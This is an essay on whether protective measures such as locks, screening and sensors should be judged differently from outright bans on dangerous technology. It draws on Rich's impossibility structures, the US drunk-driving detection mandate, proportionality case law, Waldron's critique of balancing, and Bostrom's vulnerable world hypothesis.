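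People on both sides also have an interest in not organising their lives around precautions. Hospitals and cities may have to spend heavily on preparing for an epidemic if anyone can buy a synthesiser, but under a ban the wheat researcher has to organise her career around what a few criminals might do. She can object to the ban for the same reason that the injunction seemed fair to the woman in the garden.

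Ripstein's approach therefore gives a stronger reason to restrict a particular laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus carelessly than to restrict everyone who owns a useful machine. It could support a general ban if the technology endangered other people even when used carefully, because every user would then be like the man with the cans.

### Who pays for the locks

*Situational crime prevention* aims to reduce crime by changing places and products, for example with better lighting, gates and guards, rather than by changing offenders. In 2000 Andrew von Hirsch, David Garland and Alison Wakefield edited a volume on its ethics, in which several contributors questioned whether such measures are as harmless as they look. Antony Duff and Sandra Marshall, and separately John Kleinig, considered who bears the burdens of prevention. These burdens often fall on the people whom crime threatens.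 A woman afraid to walk home may pay for taxis, give up an evening job or stop going out. Assaults in her city may then fall, but only because she has restricted her own life.

Michael Rich, the legal scholar who writes about "impossibility structures", raises a similar concern about government mandates in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013). A victim is less to blame for a crime than the offender, so the state needs a stronger reason to interfere with her than with him. Rich imagines a law that makes email providers block every message containing a Social Security number, so that fraudsters can't trick people into emailing theirs. The law would also stop a woman from emailing her own number to her accountant. It would limit her liberty for her own protection, which many people object to even when the protection works.

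Private precautions can also move a crime from one victim to another. Rich describes the standard example, in which some car owners fit a visible lock to the steering wheel and the thief steals a different car, quite possibly from someone who could not afford a lock. If enough owners use locks, thieves may give up on cars altogether, which would benefit people without locks too. Whether a lock helps or harms the neighbours therefore depends partly on how many other people have one. The same could be true of laboratories, if a thief who gives up on a well-guarded university turns to a poorer one.

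Protection can also exclude people. Von Hirsch and Clifford Shearing wrote in the same volume about exclusion from public space, including places such as shopping centres that private companies own but the public uses every day. An owner's right to turn people away from a single house does little harm. But if one company owns most of a town's shops, its guards can use the same right to turn away teenagers who look like shoplifters, even though most of them may never have stolen anything. Those teenagers lose something close to the freedom to walk down a street.

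This weakens the argument that a lock takes nothing from anyone because the owner already had a right to exclude. That argument works for a freezer but is less convincing when other people have nowhere else to go. A rule against stealing seems more respectful than the guards, because it admits every teenager on the assumption that he will behave and penalises only those who do not. However, not every barrier is insulting. Alarm tags on clothes allow a shop to let everybody in, and may be why it doesn't need to judge people by their appearance.

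### "Shouldn't" and "can't"

Rich's impossibility structures have three defining marks.

1. The government imposes them. A homeowner who puts bars on her windows is not creating one, but a government that makes every homeowner do so is.
2. They aim to make a crime practically impossible, and not merely unwise. A camera at a traffic light makes it likely that the police will catch a driver who runs a red light. A device that senses the light and applies the brakes prevents her from running it at all.
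3. They apply to everybody, without any court first finding that a particular person is dangerous. A judge who orders a convicted drunk driver to fit an alcohol lock is using an ordinary method of crime control. A law that requires the lock in every new car creates an impossibility structure.

The third mark matters most ethically. A conviction gives the state a reason to limit a person's liberty, and without a conviction the state needs another reason. Rich's category also differs from protection because its first mark excludes a laboratory's own freezer lock. The category could include a ban on DNA synthesisers, if the purpose were to make biological attacks practically impossible for everyone.

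Some scholars deny that impossibility structures are anything new. Governments have long made crime harder, for example by requiring steering-column locks or closing roads where men drive around looking for prostitutes, and these scholars see an impossibility structure as a very effective version of the same thing. Rich replies that the older methods still address a would-be offender's reasoning, because they make crime less attractive in the hope that he will decide against it. In Rich's terms, people subject to the older methods "shouldn't" commit a crime, whereas under an impossibility structure they "can't".

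Rules and barriers do differ, but it isn't obvious that a rule is always more respectful. A driver who stays off the road because she might kill someone has understood the point of the rule, but if she stays off only because police are nearby, she is responding to a threat, and it isn't clear that threatening her is much more respectful than using a lock. The best case for rules is that people can break them, which lets a person show that she deserves trust by keeping a rule and also lets her break it when obeying would be a mistake.

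This argument supports laws against misuse more directly than it supports restrictions on technology. A law against biological attacks forbids a would-be attacker to act but leaves the choice to him, whereas a ban on synthesisers stops him and every other would-be buyer from getting one. That includes the wheat researcher, who never wanted to do anything the ban was meant to prevent. Someone who prefers rules to barriers out of respect for people's choices should be uneasy about the ban too.

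### What a barrier takes away

A burglar stopped by a barred window has no legal complaint, because nobody has a right to commit crimes. But Rich notes that people often accept a law on the understanding that the police will not enforce it every time. Drivers who support speed limits complain about speed traps, and some American jurisdictions have banned the traps. Part of the reason is that a speed limit is only a rough guide to dangerous driving. A device that held every car to the limit would hold drivers back whenever they could have safely gone faster.

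A barrier can also stop lawful conduct. Rich asks how often this happens and what the conduct is. An internet filter against child pornography will sometimes block lawful speech, which the US Constitution protects, before anyone can hear it. By contrast, if a barrier against making an illegal drug also stops people from making a similar poison that has no use, hardly anyone loses anything. Errors are most likely when a crime depends on what someone intends, because a machine usually can't measure intentions. The filters that companies put on AI systems have the same problem.

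A barrier often has to collect information about people who have done nothing illegal in order to distinguish a crime from something that resembles one. Insurers, advertisers and the police may want that information. Rich adds that once a speed-limiting device is in every car, it would be easy to attach a location tracker to it. So a barrier can raise some of the same worries about mass surveillance as enforcing a ban does.

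Another problem with barriers is that breaking the law is occasionally the right thing to do. A driver may have to speed to get an injured passenger to hospital, and a captain may have to enter a forbidden port in a storm. Under a rule, a prosecutor would normally drop such a case or a court would accept that the act was necessary, but a barrier prevents the act before anyone can consider the reason for it. Lawbreaking can also expose an unjust law. Virginia convicted Richard and Mildred Loving under its ban on interracial marriage, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban when they challenged their convictions. If the state had been able to make such marriages impossible, there would have been no convictions to challenge. People may also not notice that a barrier has removed an option, or not know that the government was responsible.

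The strength of this objection depends on the law. It is strong against automatic enforcement of laws on marriage, speech or protest, where legislatures have often been wrong. A barrier against releasing a deadly virus is much less vulnerable to it, since it is hard to imagine a release that would be a useful protest or a justified exception. The objection has more force against a ban on an entire line of research, which might later prove mistaken.

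Rich also worries that when a barrier prevents a crime, there is no trial or punishment to teach the public that the conduct is wrong. The few who get past the barrier are likely to be the most determined offenders, and the police may have moved on to other crimes by then. Some people who are stopped may switch to a different crime.

### A car that will not start for a drunk driver

Rich tests his framework on the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the car industry began developing in 2008. A sensor would measure the driver's alcohol level through her breath or skin, and the car would not move if she was over the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre of blood.

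A car sensor that stops drunk people from driving should be one of the easiest impossibility structures to defend. Drunk driving requires a machine that can carry the sensor, and the law largely defines the crime by a number the sensor can measure. The crime endangers others, so preventing it is not paternalistic. In the United States in 2009, crashes involving a drunk driver killed more than 10,000 people, almost a third of all road deaths. Driving after drinking is also not the kind of freedom a constitution protects.

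The system can still stop the wrong people, and Rich distinguishes two ways it might do so. In an "expected" false positive, the sensor works as designed but measures a driver just under the limit as slightly over it. In an "erroneous" false positive, the sensor malfunctions and might stop someone who has drunk nothing.

Near the limit, engineers can stop more of the drivers who are over it only by also stopping more who are under it. Rich assumes a sensor that is accurate to within 0.0003 grams per decilitre. If the car stops anyone who measures 0.0800 or more, a driver whose true level is 0.0801 might measure 0.0798 and drive away. Setting the cut-off at 0.0797 catches every driver who is really at or over the limit, but it may also stop drivers who have broken no law, with true levels as low as 0.0794.

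Rich recommends the lower cut-off. Alcohol affects driving even below the limit, so these drivers create some risk, and losing the use of a car for an evening is a minor burden compared with a death. He notes that this reverses William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The maxim is about punishment, and a driver whose car will not start has not been punished. A barrier can therefore be allowed more errors than a court, although each error still burdens somebody.

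Malfunctions are more serious, because they can stop a sober driver who needs to get to work, buy food or see a doctor. A hearing before each refusal would defeat the purpose of the system. Rich thinks a hearing afterwards might be enough, with the device keeping a record so that a driver who was wrongly refused can get a remedy. He also wants strict reliability standards and yearly inspections.

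The ratio of sober to drunk drivers the system stops depends heavily on when they drive. Rich cites a survey in which 2.2% of drivers on weekend nights in 2007 were over the limit. Suppose a sensor is wrong once in every 1,000 readings, whether the driver is drunk or sober. Out of a million drivers on those nights, it would correctly stop about 22,000 and wrongly stop about 980, or one sober driver for every 22 drunk ones. Now suppose only one driver in 10,000 is over the limit on weekday mornings. Out of a million, the same sensor would correctly stop about 100 and wrongly stop about 1,000. Morning commuters would have good reason to think it was mostly a nuisance.

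Emergencies are harder still. In Rich's example, a husband who is over the limit is the only person who can drive his pregnant wife to hospital, and keeping the car off the road may be more dangerous than letting him drive. An override button would help him, but people who have been drinking are bad at judging whether they face a real emergency, and many would press it to get home. If pressing it also called the police, sober people whose sensors had failed would have to persuade an officer that they were sober. Rich leaves open whether there should be an override, adding that a system without one might discourage people from drinking when they know someone may need a lift.

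A rule against drunk driving works better for the husband than a barrier would, because he can break it, explain himself afterwards and perhaps escape punishment. But it gives less protection to the person he might hit on the way, since his explanation would not help her.

One compromise may be to use the barrier only for the worst cases. According to Rich, nearly 10,000 people died in 2010 in crashes that involved a driver over the limit of 0.08, and more than 6,000 of those deaths involved a driver above 0.15. A sensor set at 0.15 would hardly ever stop a sober driver because of a small measuring error, though a malfunction still could. The police could still enforce the 0.08 limit. This system would fail to prevent a few thousand deaths a year that a perfect sensor set at 0.08 might prevent, and some drivers might assume they are fit to drive because the car starts. But it would leave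 borderline cases to people's own judgement and override that judgement only when drink has badly impaired it.

### The American mandate

Rich wrote before any law required the technology. Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act tells NHTSA to require impaired-driving prevention technology in new passenger vehicles. The law is broader than Rich's example. Mondaq's *The Government Mandated "Kill Switch" Coming To A Vehicle Near You* (2026) explains that carmakers could measure blood alcohol, monitor the driver's behavior, or do both. A system that monitored behavior might track the driver's eyes or steering and would have to infer impairment. Because it would measure signs that usually accompany the crime rather than the crime itself, it would probably stop more people who had done nothing wrong than a system that measured blood alcohol.

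NHTSA has taken only one formal step towards a standard, a January 2024 advance notice of proposed rulemaking titled *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), which sought the information the agency would need. NHTSA has pointed out that the law extends the deadline if a standard cannot meet the usual legal requirements for vehicle safety rules. When it reported to Congress again in February 2026, the agency called the error rate near the legal limit "unacceptably high" and gave no timeline, according to Hughes's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026). *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a critical piece from the conservative outlet The Blaze, reports that the agency had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule by 24 October 2026.

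Much of the delay is due to the number of mistakes that even a very accurate system could make. The Blaze reports NHTSA's estimate that Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and that a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions or tens of millions of mistakes, either failing to stop drunk drivers or stopping sober ones. One mistake in every 1,000 trips would come to 227 million a year, so the agency presumably assumed that the errors would affect only some trips. In The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* (2026), the carmakers' trade association warns that a false positive on one trip in 10,000 could stop thousands of sober drivers every day. Using NHTSA's estimate of trips, the figure would be about 62,000 a day.

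The political debate has focused on a different fear. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and suggest that the government could use it to control people's cars. Mondaq notes that the law gives no federal agency a way to disable a car remotely, since the car's own software would make the decision. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, objects even to the software making it. The Independent reports his example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet and whose car then classifies her as impaired. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against his attempt to remove the law's funding, and a bill to repeal the law was still waiting for a committee vote the following month.

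Massie's example is a better objection than the remote switch. The mother has nobody to explain herself to when it matters, and the car may leave her in the snow. But Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost five members of her family when a drunk driver hit their car in 2019, campaigns for the law. She thinks that each request for more time means more deaths. A false positive rate low enough to satisfy Massie may be years away, and Abbas Taylor is right that waiting does harm.

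Americans have rejected a barrier of this kind before. Rich recalls that in the 1970s NHTSA briefly required new cars to have a device that kept them from starting unless the driver wore a seat belt. The public was furious and Congress forbade the requirement. But the seat-belt device mainly protected drivers from themselves, so its rejection is limited evidence of how people would react to a device that protects everyone else on the road.

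### What barriers spare people

A comparison between a barrier and a rule is unfair if it counts the barrier's errors but not the burdens of enforcing the rule. American police made more than 1.4 million arrests for drunk driving in 2010. At checkpoints, they arrest about one driver in a hundred, according to expert testimony that Rich cites, so they stop the other 99 for nothing. A first arrest can cost the driver more than $10,000 in legal fees and other expenses. Repeat offenders may go to prison, lose their jobs and damage their families. If the drunk driver's car had not started, there would have been no arrest and nobody would have been in danger.

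Barriers also treat people more equally in one important respect. The police decide where to put checkpoints, and critics say they can use this power to target poor or minority neighbourhoods. Prosecutors decide whom to charge, and judges decide how severely to sentence. Rich points out that all these choices leave room for prejudice, whereas a sensor applies the same limit to every driver. This is a strong argument for anyone the police are likely to stop without good reason, because a rule meant to respect drivers' choices may subject them to regular questioning by armed officers.

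However, a barrier that applies equally does not burden people equally. Someone in a city can take a taxi when her car refuses to start, but a night-shift worker in the country may lose a day's pay. Barriers also involve discretion. Rich observes that the cut-off is a design decision, as is whether a broken sensor leaves the car locked or usable. A police officer's bad decision affects the driver in front of him, while a regulator's bad decision about a sensor affects millions of drivers. The regulator's decision is at least public, and people can challenge it before it takes effect. That reduces the republican worry about unchecked power, compared with an officer whose reasons nobody records, as long as people who are wrongly stopped have somewhere to complain.

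The claim that barriers are disrespectful is weakest when people want the barrier themselves. A woman who is sober in the afternoon may be glad that her car will not start at midnight, because she knows how badly she judges whether she is fit to drive once she has had four drinks. Stopping her then resembles stopping Mill's man at the unsafe bridge, who does not want to fall into the river. Unlike her, some drivers do not want the device, and the law would impose it on them too. But most drivers are also pedestrians, passengers and parents, and many would probably accept a reliable device in their own cars if everyone else had one.

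Reliability is the difficult part of that bargain, for other technologies as well as cars. Imagine a DNA synthesiser that refused only to make the genes of a few deadly viruses. The wheat researcher would have no reason to mind it, and she would prefer it to a law, however respectfully worded, that forbade her to own the machine. If it refused her wheat genes once a week, she might prefer a rule against misuse and to be trusted with an unrestricted machine. A potential victim might still prefer the unreliable machine, because a rule against misuse would leave her relying on every owner to obey it.

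## The case that one test should judge both

Ripstein pointed out that there is liberty on both sides in the case of the neighbour who shoots at cans. According to the third position on protection and restriction, the same is true of almost every measure a laboratory or government might take. Locks, badge readers and bans all reduce what some people can do to make others safer. The important questions are how much freedom a measure takes away, who loses it, and whether a less restrictive measure would have worked.

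The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend a stark version of this view. Wittes (2011), in *Against a Crude Balance*, quotes their claim that there is "a straightforward tradeoff between liberty and security". They imagine a frontier at which a government has already taken every step that makes people safer without reducing their freedom, so any further gain in security means a loss of liberty. Wittes notes that they accept that both can improve before a government reaches the frontier. Fixing a broken freezer lock in a laboratory, for example, would improve security without reducing liberty.

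Wittes also discusses critics of the trade-off, who point to measures that don't fit it. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that door locks, burglar alarms and tall fences improve security without reducing privacy, and that security reduces privacy only when it depends on identifying people. By that standard, the badge reader reduces privacy and the freezer lock doesn't, although both are protective. David Cole, another law professor, adds that people can give up liberty and get hardly any security in return. These are good objections to the idea that liberty and security always conflict, but not to a single test, because a sensible test would approve a lock that burdens nobody and reject a ban that makes nobody safer.

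### Four steps

The best-developed test of this kind is the proportionality test. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), British judges derived it from a Canadian case of 1986, *R v Oakes*. Judges have since applied similar reasoning to measures as different as asset freezes and the bulk interception of messages. A standard British statement comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), which concerned the Treasury's decision to restrict an Iranian bank's access to British financial markets because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. As UK Human Rights Blog (2013) reports the judgment, a court must decide:

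1. whether the measure's objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right;
2. whether the measure has a rational connection to that objective;
3. whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure;
4. whether, given how severe the consequences are, the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the interests of the community.

Lord Reed, one of the judges, worded the third step more carefully, so that a less intrusive measure counts only if it would not unacceptably compromise the objective. A government therefore can't defend a ban merely by showing that every alternative is slightly less effective, but it doesn't have to accept an alternative that leaves most of the danger in place.

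Courts apply the test to public authorities, so a laboratory that buys its own badge reader would not normally have to pass it. Suppose instead that the government orders every poxvirus laboratory to install a badge reader and separately bans the mousepox experiment.

Both measures pass the first step, since few aims are more important than keeping a deadly virus away from people who would release it. The second step is harder to pass. The badge reader helps keep outsiders out but doesn't stop a virologist with a valid badge from walking out with a vial. The ban helps only if a malicious reader would have learned the method from this experiment, so banning a repeat of published work would achieve much less than banning the original experiment. The ban could also make people less safe. Wittes quotes the legal scholar Laura Donohue, who warns that stopping microbiologists from publishing or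 sharing knowledge may weaken a country's response to natural outbreaks as well as biological attacks.

At the third step, the badge reader passes if the alternative is an ordinary key, because a key is easy to copy, leaves no record of who used it, and is hardly less of a burden. The ban has stronger alternatives. The government could allow the experiment only in a single high-security laboratory, which would reduce the risk of theft, or let it go ahead and review the paper before publication, which would make the method harder to copy. If the two measures together would remove nearly all the danger, the ban fails the third step and the court doesn't need to consider the fourth.

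If they would not, the court has to compare what each side stands to lose. The badge reader takes a few seconds of staff time a day and some privacy. The ban lowers the chance of an epidemic, but it closes off a line of inquiry for researchers and perhaps deprives farmers of a way to control rodent plagues. The ban might well pass the test. A ban on all poxvirus research would be much harder to justify, because it would also stop work on vaccines and treatments.

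So the badge reader passes easily, and the ban passes only if certain facts are true. Most people would expect roughly this result, and the test reaches it without assuming that restrictions are worse than protective measures.

### How much to trust the government

Two judges can apply the same four steps and reach different results. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) concerned Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen whose assets the British government froze worldwide a month after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The government also made it a crime, with a few exceptions, for others to deal with him.

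The majority upheld the freeze. They thought the government needed to show only that the freeze made some plausible contribution to restraining Russia. It might do so by signalling to Shvidler and others with ties to the Russian elite that such ties have consequences. They accepted that the effect on his family was severe, but noted that he could get licences to pay for basic needs and that sanctions often have to be severe and open-ended to work.

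Lord Leggatt dissented, finding no rational connection between freezing Shvidler's assets and the aim of the sanctions. He also thought judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to the government on whether its own treatment of a person is fair. UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (2025) quotes his objection to imposing such limits on someone "who has done nothing unlawful".

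This is close to the argument that restricting innocent people needs a special justification, except that Leggatt makes it within the proportionality test. A judge who shares his view can demand strong evidence before letting the government restrict a harmless virologist, while a more deferential judge can accept a plausible explanation. Adopting the test therefore turns part of the disagreement about innocent people into a disagreement about how much proof to require. The majority deferred because they thought ministers were better placed than judges to assess national security and foreign relations. Ministers could make the same argument about assessing the threat from biological weapons, but they have less claim to know how valuable an experiment is to medicine.

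### Screening and banning, in figures

A calculation with invented figures shows how the third and fourth steps might work. Suppose that 100,000 people use a device and each gets 100 units of benefit. Without any safeguards, misuse will cause *H* units of harm in total. Screening buyers reduces each user's benefit by 5 units and prevents 80% of the harm. A ban removes all the benefit and prevents 95% of the harm, since a few people will still get the device illegally.

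| Policy | Benefit to users | Remaining harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10 million | *H* | 10 million − *H* |
| Screening | 9.5 million | 0.2*H* | 9.5 million − 0.2*H* |
| Ban | 0 | 0.05*H* | −0.05*H* |

Users lose 0.5 million units under screening, which prevents 0.8*H* of harm, so screening is better than doing nothing when *H* is above about 0.63 million. If a ban replaces screening, users lose another 9.5 million units and the ban prevents a further 0.15*H* of harm, which is worthwhile only when *H* is above about 63 million. The harm has to be about a hundred times greater to justify the ban than to justify screening.

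The ban is also better than no measure once *H* is above about 10.5 million, which can mislead people. If *H* is 30 million, a minister could truthfully say that a ban would leave society 18.5 million units better off than doing nothing, but screening would leave it another 5 million better off than the ban. The third step of the test is meant to catch this mistake.

The result depends heavily on how well screening works. If screening prevented only half the harm, the ban would be better above about 21 million. At 90%, the threshold would be 190 million, and at 95%, the ban would never be better. Writers on AI policy call the general problem of losing good uses while preventing bad ones the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

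The benefit may also vary widely between users, even if the average is 100 units. Suppose that a hundred medical researchers get 50,000 units each, and everyone else gets about 50. The total is still 10 million, so the table doesn't change. But the government should now consider a fourth policy, which is to ban the device for everyone except those researchers. This would preserve 5 million units of benefit. If it also prevented 94% of the harm, and the licences cost very little, it would be better than both screening and a total ban whenever *H* was between about 32 million and 500 million.

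### Who loses and who gains

The table adds the users' benefits to other people's losses as if they all belonged to one person. The philosopher of law Jeremy Waldron questioned this way of thinking in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reprinted in Dyzenhaus's *Civil Rights and Security* (2017).

Waldron accepts that liberty and risk both come in degrees. The usual argument for a "new balance" is that people were willing to bear a certain risk for their liberties, and since those liberties have turned out to be riskier than anyone thought, people must give some of them up. But Waldron points out that they could instead keep their liberties and bear the greater risk, which would call for courage. If *H* rises from 50 million to 80 million, a ban comes out ahead in the table, where screening did before. This result depends on counting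 a unit of harm and a unit of lost benefit as equally important, and the rise in *H* is no evidence that they are.

Waldron had four concerns. Rights may not be open to this kind of calculation. The loss of liberty may fall on a few people while the majority gains the security. A state that acquires new powers to fight terrorism can use them for other purposes. And people may support a measure because it comforts them, without knowing whether it will work. The proportionality test deals with the last concern directly, since a purely symbolic measure has no rational connection to safety. A court can also weigh the danger of abuse against the measure, though a government is unlikely to draw attention to that danger. The first two concerns are harder to address.

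Waldron's *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010) distinguishes trade-offs within one person's life from trade-offs between people. A seat belt law makes each driver slightly less free and much safer. Airport security is similar, because every passenger puts up with the checks and benefits from them. Waldron contrasts these cases with one in which a passenger sees some Muslim men praying before a flight, makes a fuss, and gets them removed. She may gain a little security, but only the men lose liberty.

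The invented device can have the same problem. Suppose that *H* is 70 million and the risk falls equally on 10 million people, including the 100,000 users. Replacing screening with a ban would prevent another 10.5 million units of harm, or about 1 unit per person, but each user would lose 95 units of benefit. The ban would produce a net gain of 1 million units, but no user would trade 95 units of benefit for 1 unit of safety if the choice affected only her.

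However, people other than the users might also have a complaint. An average risk of 1 unit each could mean that a few people die and everyone else is unharmed. Without the ban, those few would die so that others could enjoy the device, and they too could say that society had sacrificed them for the greater good. Waldron stresses that people can lose safety as well as liberty for others' sake. He gives the example of Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man whom London police shot dead in 2005 because they took him for a terrorist. The state killed him, which many people think is worse than failing to prevent a killing by someone else. Even so, it would be strange to worry about how losses are distributed only when a ban causes them.

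Waldron's concern about rights goes beyond averages. He thinks rights are supposed to limit how much a society can ask one person to give up for others, and a right that gave way whenever overriding it produced a better total would set no limit. Yet he allows that a very great increase in danger might justify rethinking some rights, though not the ban on torture. The freedom to own a DNA synthesiser is surely among the rights that could give way. For technology, then, his argument supports giving extra weight to a heavy loss that falls on one person. The proportionality test can give that weight because its fourth step includes the severity of the consequences for the individual, while the table can do so only if someone adjusts the figures.

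Whether a burden is shared or concentrated also does not depend on whether the measure is protective or restrictive. A seat belt law restricts how people use cars, but everyone shares the burden. A badge reader is protective, but a director who programs it to refuse staff of one nationality puts the whole burden on them. The removal of the praying passengers was also a form of access control. Waldron's objection is therefore a reason to ask who bears the burden of any measure, including a protective one.

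Tamar Meisels agrees with Waldron that "balance" is a poor metaphor but draws a different conclusion. In *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* (2005), she imagines a social contract that people enter to be secure. She argues that liberty and personal safety can't be balanced against each other, because safety is a prerequisite of liberty. This is persuasive for someone who can't leave her house without fear of being killed. But liberty requires only a certain level of safety, and people who are already fairly safe can reasonably disagree about whether to give up a useful machine to become slightly safer.

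### Why American courts single out total bans

American courts sometimes treat a total ban as more than a large restriction, which is all it should be if only the size of the burden matters. In most constitutional cases, a judge decides whether a law limits a protected right and then compares the law's aims with its methods. Joseph Blocher's *Bans* (2019) examines cases in which courts skip the comparison and strike a law down because it is a ban. In 1994, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down a town's restrictions on yard signs because they closed off an important means of communication. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Court struck down Washington's handgun ban partly because it prohibited an entire class of weapons.

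As Blocher says, every law is a ban on whatever it prohibits, so a judge who calls a ban total has to decide what it is a total ban of. Blocher compares this with property law, where courts must decide what counts as the whole property before they can work out what fraction of it a regulation has taken. A rule against building above a railway station takes all of the owner's rights to the air above the station, but only part of the owner's rights to the whole site.

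The mousepox ban has the same problem. It rules out one experiment entirely, but that experiment is a modest part of poxvirus research and a tiny part of virology. A virologist will call the ban total, while the government will call it a narrow limit on a large field.

The Supreme Court had this argument about access control in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), which concerned a law against commercial websites letting children see harmful material. Justice Kennedy invoked the rule against closing off an entire medium. Other justices replied that the law closed nothing off, because it only required websites to check for adult identification before showing the material. Both sides accepted the rule but disagreed about whether an identity check could amount to a total ban.

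Blocher considers three explanations of why a ban might deserve special treatment and finds a functional one most useful. On this explanation, calling a law a ban is shorthand for saying that it leaves people too little ability to do what the right is for. This would explain why *Heller* protected handguns, which the Court considered the typical weapon of self-defence, while lower courts have mostly refused to treat bans on certain semi-automatic rifles as automatically invalid. It would also explain why the Supreme Court upheld a complete ban on signs on public property in Los Angeles, where people had plenty of other ways to communicate.

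The second explanation is that some parts of a right are essential whatever their practical value. A law against carrying guns anywhere in public, for example, arguably abolishes the right to "bear" arms. This is hard to apply to research, because no constitutional text or long tradition lists the essential parts of science. The third explanation concerns motive. A law that bans one disfavoured thing and ignores equally dangerous ones may be a sign of prejudice. Blocher discusses a similar idea from the legal scholar Jamal Greene, who thinks proportionality suits cases where a government acts clumsily but in good faith, and treating rights as absolute suits cases of bigotry or corruption.

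If the functional explanation is right, as it seems to be for most technology, these cases support a single test. On that explanation, a total ban is a very heavy burden, which judges can recognise without working through every step of the test. The explanation from motive is an exception, because a ban that applied only to virologists of one religion should fail even if its expected benefits outweighed the harms. A badge reader that refused to admit those virologists should fail for the same reason.

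Under property law, a government may keep a regulation that removes all productive use of someone's land, but it must compensate the owner. Applied to technology, this rule would let a government ban a dangerous machine as long as it paid the people who could no longer use theirs. The rule would avoid one weakness of Nozick's principle of compensation, because a researcher with a rare machine would have as good a claim to compensation as a driver.

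### When a lock falls with the ban

In *Heller*, the US Supreme Court struck down Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban and its requirement that owners, with some exceptions, keep their guns locked or disassembled when not in use. The storage rule was a protective measure, because it let people own guns and guarded against misuse. But a locked or disassembled gun is hard to use against an intruder, and the Court regarded self-defence as the core of the right to bear arms.

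Blocher and Miller (2016), in *What Is Gun Control?*, ask what would have happened if the same duty had come from a law that never mentioned guns. Under ordinary negligence law, a court could have held that reasonable care requires owners to lock up their guns, and that an owner who doesn't must compensate anyone injured as a result. They call the effect of such a law an *incidental burden*, in contrast to the *direct burden* of a law about guns. They argue that an incidental burden might still raise a constitutional question, depending on its history, its purpose, how much it matters to the individual, and how reviewing it would affect the legal system.

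Their distinction also applies to laboratories. Suppose new building regulations require every laboratory to install an expensive air filter, and a small university closes its virology department because it can't afford one. The virologists lose as much as they would under a ban on their work. If only the size of the burden matters, the regulations and the ban should face the same test. There are reasons to treat them differently. A rule that also applies to chemists and dentists is less likely to be a disguised attack on virology, and courts could hardly demand a special justification for every general law that happens to make some valuable activity harder. But these reasons concern motive and the workload of courts, not how much the virologists have lost.

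### What remains of the difference

Someone who accepts the single test can still distinguish a private lock from a public ban, because a laboratory that locks its own freezer limits nobody's rights and so has nothing to justify under the test. A lock does have to be justified if the state orders it or if it restricts access to something that other people can't do without.

Another difference is that the benefits lost to a ban are harder to measure than the effects of screening. If the government screens buyers of the invented device, it can count the remaining users, complaints and cases of misuse, and then adjust the screening. If it bans the device, it may still see some misuse, but it won't see the cures or inventions that people would have produced. An estimate of 10 million units in lost benefits could be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone noticing. The court in *Shvidler* had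 evidence from more than a year of sanctions, much of it about harm to an identifiable family, but a court reviewing a ten-year-old ban on an experiment would have no comparable evidence of the benefits lost. That is a reason to put an expiry date on bans, or to let a few closely supervised laboratories continue the work.

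## Whether a ban can be enforced without surveillance

The hypothetical ban prevented 95% of the harm, on the assumption that only a few people would get the device illegally. Somebody would have to look for those people, perhaps by checking parcels, reading messages or searching homes, and the table left out the harm this would do. Suppose the ban works that well only if the government monitors all 10 million people who share the risk, and each of them loses privacy worth 1 unit of benefit. Replacing screening with the ban is then worthwhile only when *H* is above 130 million, about twice the earlier threshold of 63 million.

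Surveillance is hard to classify as either protection or restriction. Security plans usually list it with locks and badges, and it counts as protective because it doesn't ban anything. But it can reach everyone, including people with no connection to a laboratory, and many bans would achieve little without it. Someone who prefers protection because it leaves innocent people alone can't assume that surveillance will do so.

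### A place, a suspect or a population

A camera pointed at a laboratory freezer records people who chose to work in the laboratory, know about the camera, and leave its view when they go home.

If a man tries to buy a virus under a false name, the police may tap his phone. That intrudes on him far more than the camera would, but his own conduct gives them a reason, and a judge can examine their evidence first.

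Watching a population means collecting everyone's messages, purchases or movements to find out who the suspects are. Most of these people have done nothing to attract attention, and they can't avoid surveillance by working somewhere else. Watching a trade can turn into watching a population. Mill's register of poison buyers covers a single trade, but a law requiring every shop to keep the same register would create a record of much of what people do.

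In *Privacy Versus Security*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that a right to privacy yields when it directly conflicts with people's most important interests in security. A psychologist may keep a patient's secret even if revealing it would prevent a petty theft, but not if revealing it is necessary to prevent a murder. However, Himma doubts that letting American police inspect library records makes anyone safer, because terrorists are too careful to do their research with borrowed books. If he is right, privacy and security don't conflict in that case, so the principle doesn't justify the inspections.

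The principle is much easier to apply to a suspect than to a population. The police can say what they expect to learn about a suspect and what that might prevent, but nearly all the records on a population concern people who threaten nobody.

### The urn of inventions

The best-known argument for watching whole populations comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one mainly through luck.

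His main example is a world of "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. But suppose anyone could have made one by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Even if only a few people wanted to destroy a city, many cities would be lost.

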